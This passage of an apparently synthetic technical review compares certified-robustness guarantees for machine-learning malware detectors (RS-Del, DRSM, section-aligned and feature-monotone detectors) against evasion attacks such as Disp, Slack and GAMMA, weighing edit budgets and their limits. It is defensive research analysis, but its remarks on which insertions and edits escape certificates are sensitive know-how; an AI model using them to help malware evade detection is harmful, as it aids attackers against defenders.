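| Slack | 34.7 KB | About 250 times too large | Covered if it changes at most 12 chunks | Covered |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | Only the header changes count | Only the header changes count | Slightly too large |

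The number of edits determines whether RS-Del's certificate covers an attack, but edit distance is a poor guide to whether a chunk certificate does, because the location of the edits matters more. Disp can change code in hundreds of places, but if all of that code and the headers are in the first 12 chunks of DRSM-24, the attack can reverse at most 12 votes.

GAMMA looks less dangerous on this file than it is because it adds content at the end, past the point where RS-Del and DRSM stop reading. Huang and colleagues measured these attacks on Sleipnir2 programs, which are typically about 250,000 bytes long. On a program of that size, both detectors would read most of the added content. RS-Del's certificate would be about 15,000 times too small to cover the attack, and DRSM-24's would depend on how its 21 empty chunks vote.

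The section-aligned detector would have 489 votes on such a program. If every vote were for malware, its certificate would cover 244 scattered overwrites, one overwritten block of 124,416 bytes or one inserted block of 248,320 bytes. Slack would still be covered, and so would Disp if the code filled less than about 115,000 bytes. GAMMA's typical 2.1 MB would be more than eight times the limit for an inserted block. These limits are calculated for a unanimous vote, and Gibert and colleagues did not test their detector against Disp.

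### The dispute over the right budget

Huang and colleagues are right that published attacks violate DRSM's one-patch assumption, because the two they cite, Disp and Slack, both change several parts of a file.

But an attack that breaks the assumption may still fail to fool the detector. Disp and Slack almost never fooled DRSM-24, although they did better against DRSM-8. Both attacks are also far outside RS-Del's certificate, so they give no reason to prefer its budget to a patch budget. And the objection is much weaker when chunks are small, because a detector with thousands of votes can withstand hundreds of separate patches. Insertions are a more serious problem for DRSM.

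Huang and colleagues defend small budgets by citing their finding that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches with YARA's hand-written rules.

This is good evidence about rules but weak evidence about neural networks. A rule that looks for a certain string fails when the string changes, whereas a network can use clues from the whole file. The two header attacks that Huang and colleagues ran almost never fooled an undefended MalConv. The 83% is also a share of matches rather than files. If a file matches three rules on 100 bytes each, an attacker has to defeat all three, which could take more than 128 edits.

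Saha and colleagues provide better evidence for small budgets. Their white-box attack on part of the DOS header can change at most 58 bytes, and it fooled an undefended MalConv on 16.5% of files. A certificate of 137 edits rules out any successful attack of this kind on the file it covers. The benefit is modest, and no one has tested the 99.5% deletion detector on Saha and colleagues' files.

Gibert and colleagues, by contrast, call 128 bytes insufficient because the strongest attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues' tests support this view, since the three attacks that often succeeded each changed a median of more than 17,000 bytes. Huang and colleagues also describe certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes as an open challenge.

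However, an attack can make more edits than it needs. Huang and colleagues set no limit on how many edits their attacks could make, so a smaller version of the same attack might also have worked. Gibert and colleagues' results suggest the same. Inserting 1,024 bytes after the headers cut MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 42%, and inserting 2,048 or 4,096 bytes cut it only a little further, to 35.6%. Gibert and colleagues also write that payloads of a few hundred bytes can easily defeat undefended detectors, so budgets of that size are more relevant than their criticism implies.

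A lower voting threshold raises RS-Del's typical certified radius for malicious files to 578 bytes, but that is still less than the smallest insertion in Gibert and colleagues' test. They are therefore right that RS-Del's certificate does not cover most successful attacks.

The largest patch budgets also matter less in practice than their size suggests, because few attackers could overwrite the 961,000 bytes that DRSM-24 certifies. Saha and colleagues say that changing even 200 KB of a 2 MB malware file is very challenging. Adding content is much easier, so for a defender worried about published attacks, the most useful figure in the comparison is the section-aligned detector's insertion budget, as long as the attacker cannot mislead the detector about where sections begin.

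Ponte and colleagues, some of whom developed the section-aligned detector, now measure attacks by edit distance, as deletion certificates do. They argue that researchers should test detectors against increasingly strong attacks rather than at one setting. For certificates, this would mean reporting certified accuracy for each kind of change at many sizes.

### Budgets that include broken programs

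All three certificates cover changes that no attacker would make. RS-Del's 137 edits could destroy the signature at the start of the file, which Windows needs to load the program. DRSM-24's block could erase 46% of the code and data. Covering these changes makes the guarantee stronger than necessary but its radius smaller.

The radius must be smaller than the distance to the nearest file that might get a different verdict, even if that file would not run. The nearest working program with a different verdict may be much further away.

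Suppose DRSM-24 gives a file 17 malicious votes and 7 benign ones. The lead of 10 covers changes to five chunks, so the certificate covers any five changed bytes, even if each is in a different chunk. If only five chunks contain bytes that an attacker can overwrite without breaking the program, the attacker could overwrite all of those bytes and still not change the verdict while keeping the program working. The certificate covers only five bytes because it also counts edits that break the program, and a sixth byte could fall in another chunk and might change its vote.

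The defender could claim the larger guarantee only by proving that all the other bytes are essential. This is hard because attacks such as Disp modify working code without changing what it does.

A certificate can also be too strong. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A classifier certified against one changed word must give both sentences the same label, even if they should have different ones. Patch certificates have the same problem when the patch is large enough to add malicious code to a harmless program.

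### Limiting the kind of change instead of its size

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, reject the size of a change as a measure. They argue that an attacker only needs to keep the malware working, so the amount of change is "insignificant". They start from a list of the transformations available to the attacker and define a detector as robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags everything those transformations can produce from it.

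They show that it is enough if the attacker can only increase the features the detector measures and the malware score never falls when a feature increases. The number of imported functions qualifies as a feature because an attacker can easily add imports but usually needs the source code to remove them. The share of a particular byte value doesn't qualify, since adding other bytes lowers it. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand on this principle.

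The guarantee then holds for any number of transformations, even if they add megabytes of content, but it depends on the list being complete. An attacker who has the source code can remove imports, and Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must update the list as attackers gain new abilities. Restricting a detector in this way can also lower its accuracy. The MalConv without negative weights in its final layer, which follows a similar idea, had a clean accuracy of only 88.36% in Saha and colleagues' tests.

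*Towards Certified Malware Detection* also works mainly on extracted features, but it limits the size of the change to those features. It converts each program into 2,381 numbers, such as header values and byte statistics, and divides them into groups of about 50. For each of 50 votes, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining numbers. It then uses the vote share to calculate how far the numbers can move, in Euclidean distance, before the verdict might change. In its worked example, 90 malicious votes out of 100 give a radius of 0.23. This radius does not correspond to a fixed number of bytes. Unless the detector rescales its features, appending one byte changes the file size by 1, which is more than four times the radius. The radius formula also requires noise on every feature, but any given feature stays unchanged in about 72% of the votes.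 If the base classifier relied on that feature alone, a tiny change could flip all of those votes, so the certificate, unlike those of RS-Del and DRSM, is not valid for every base classifier.
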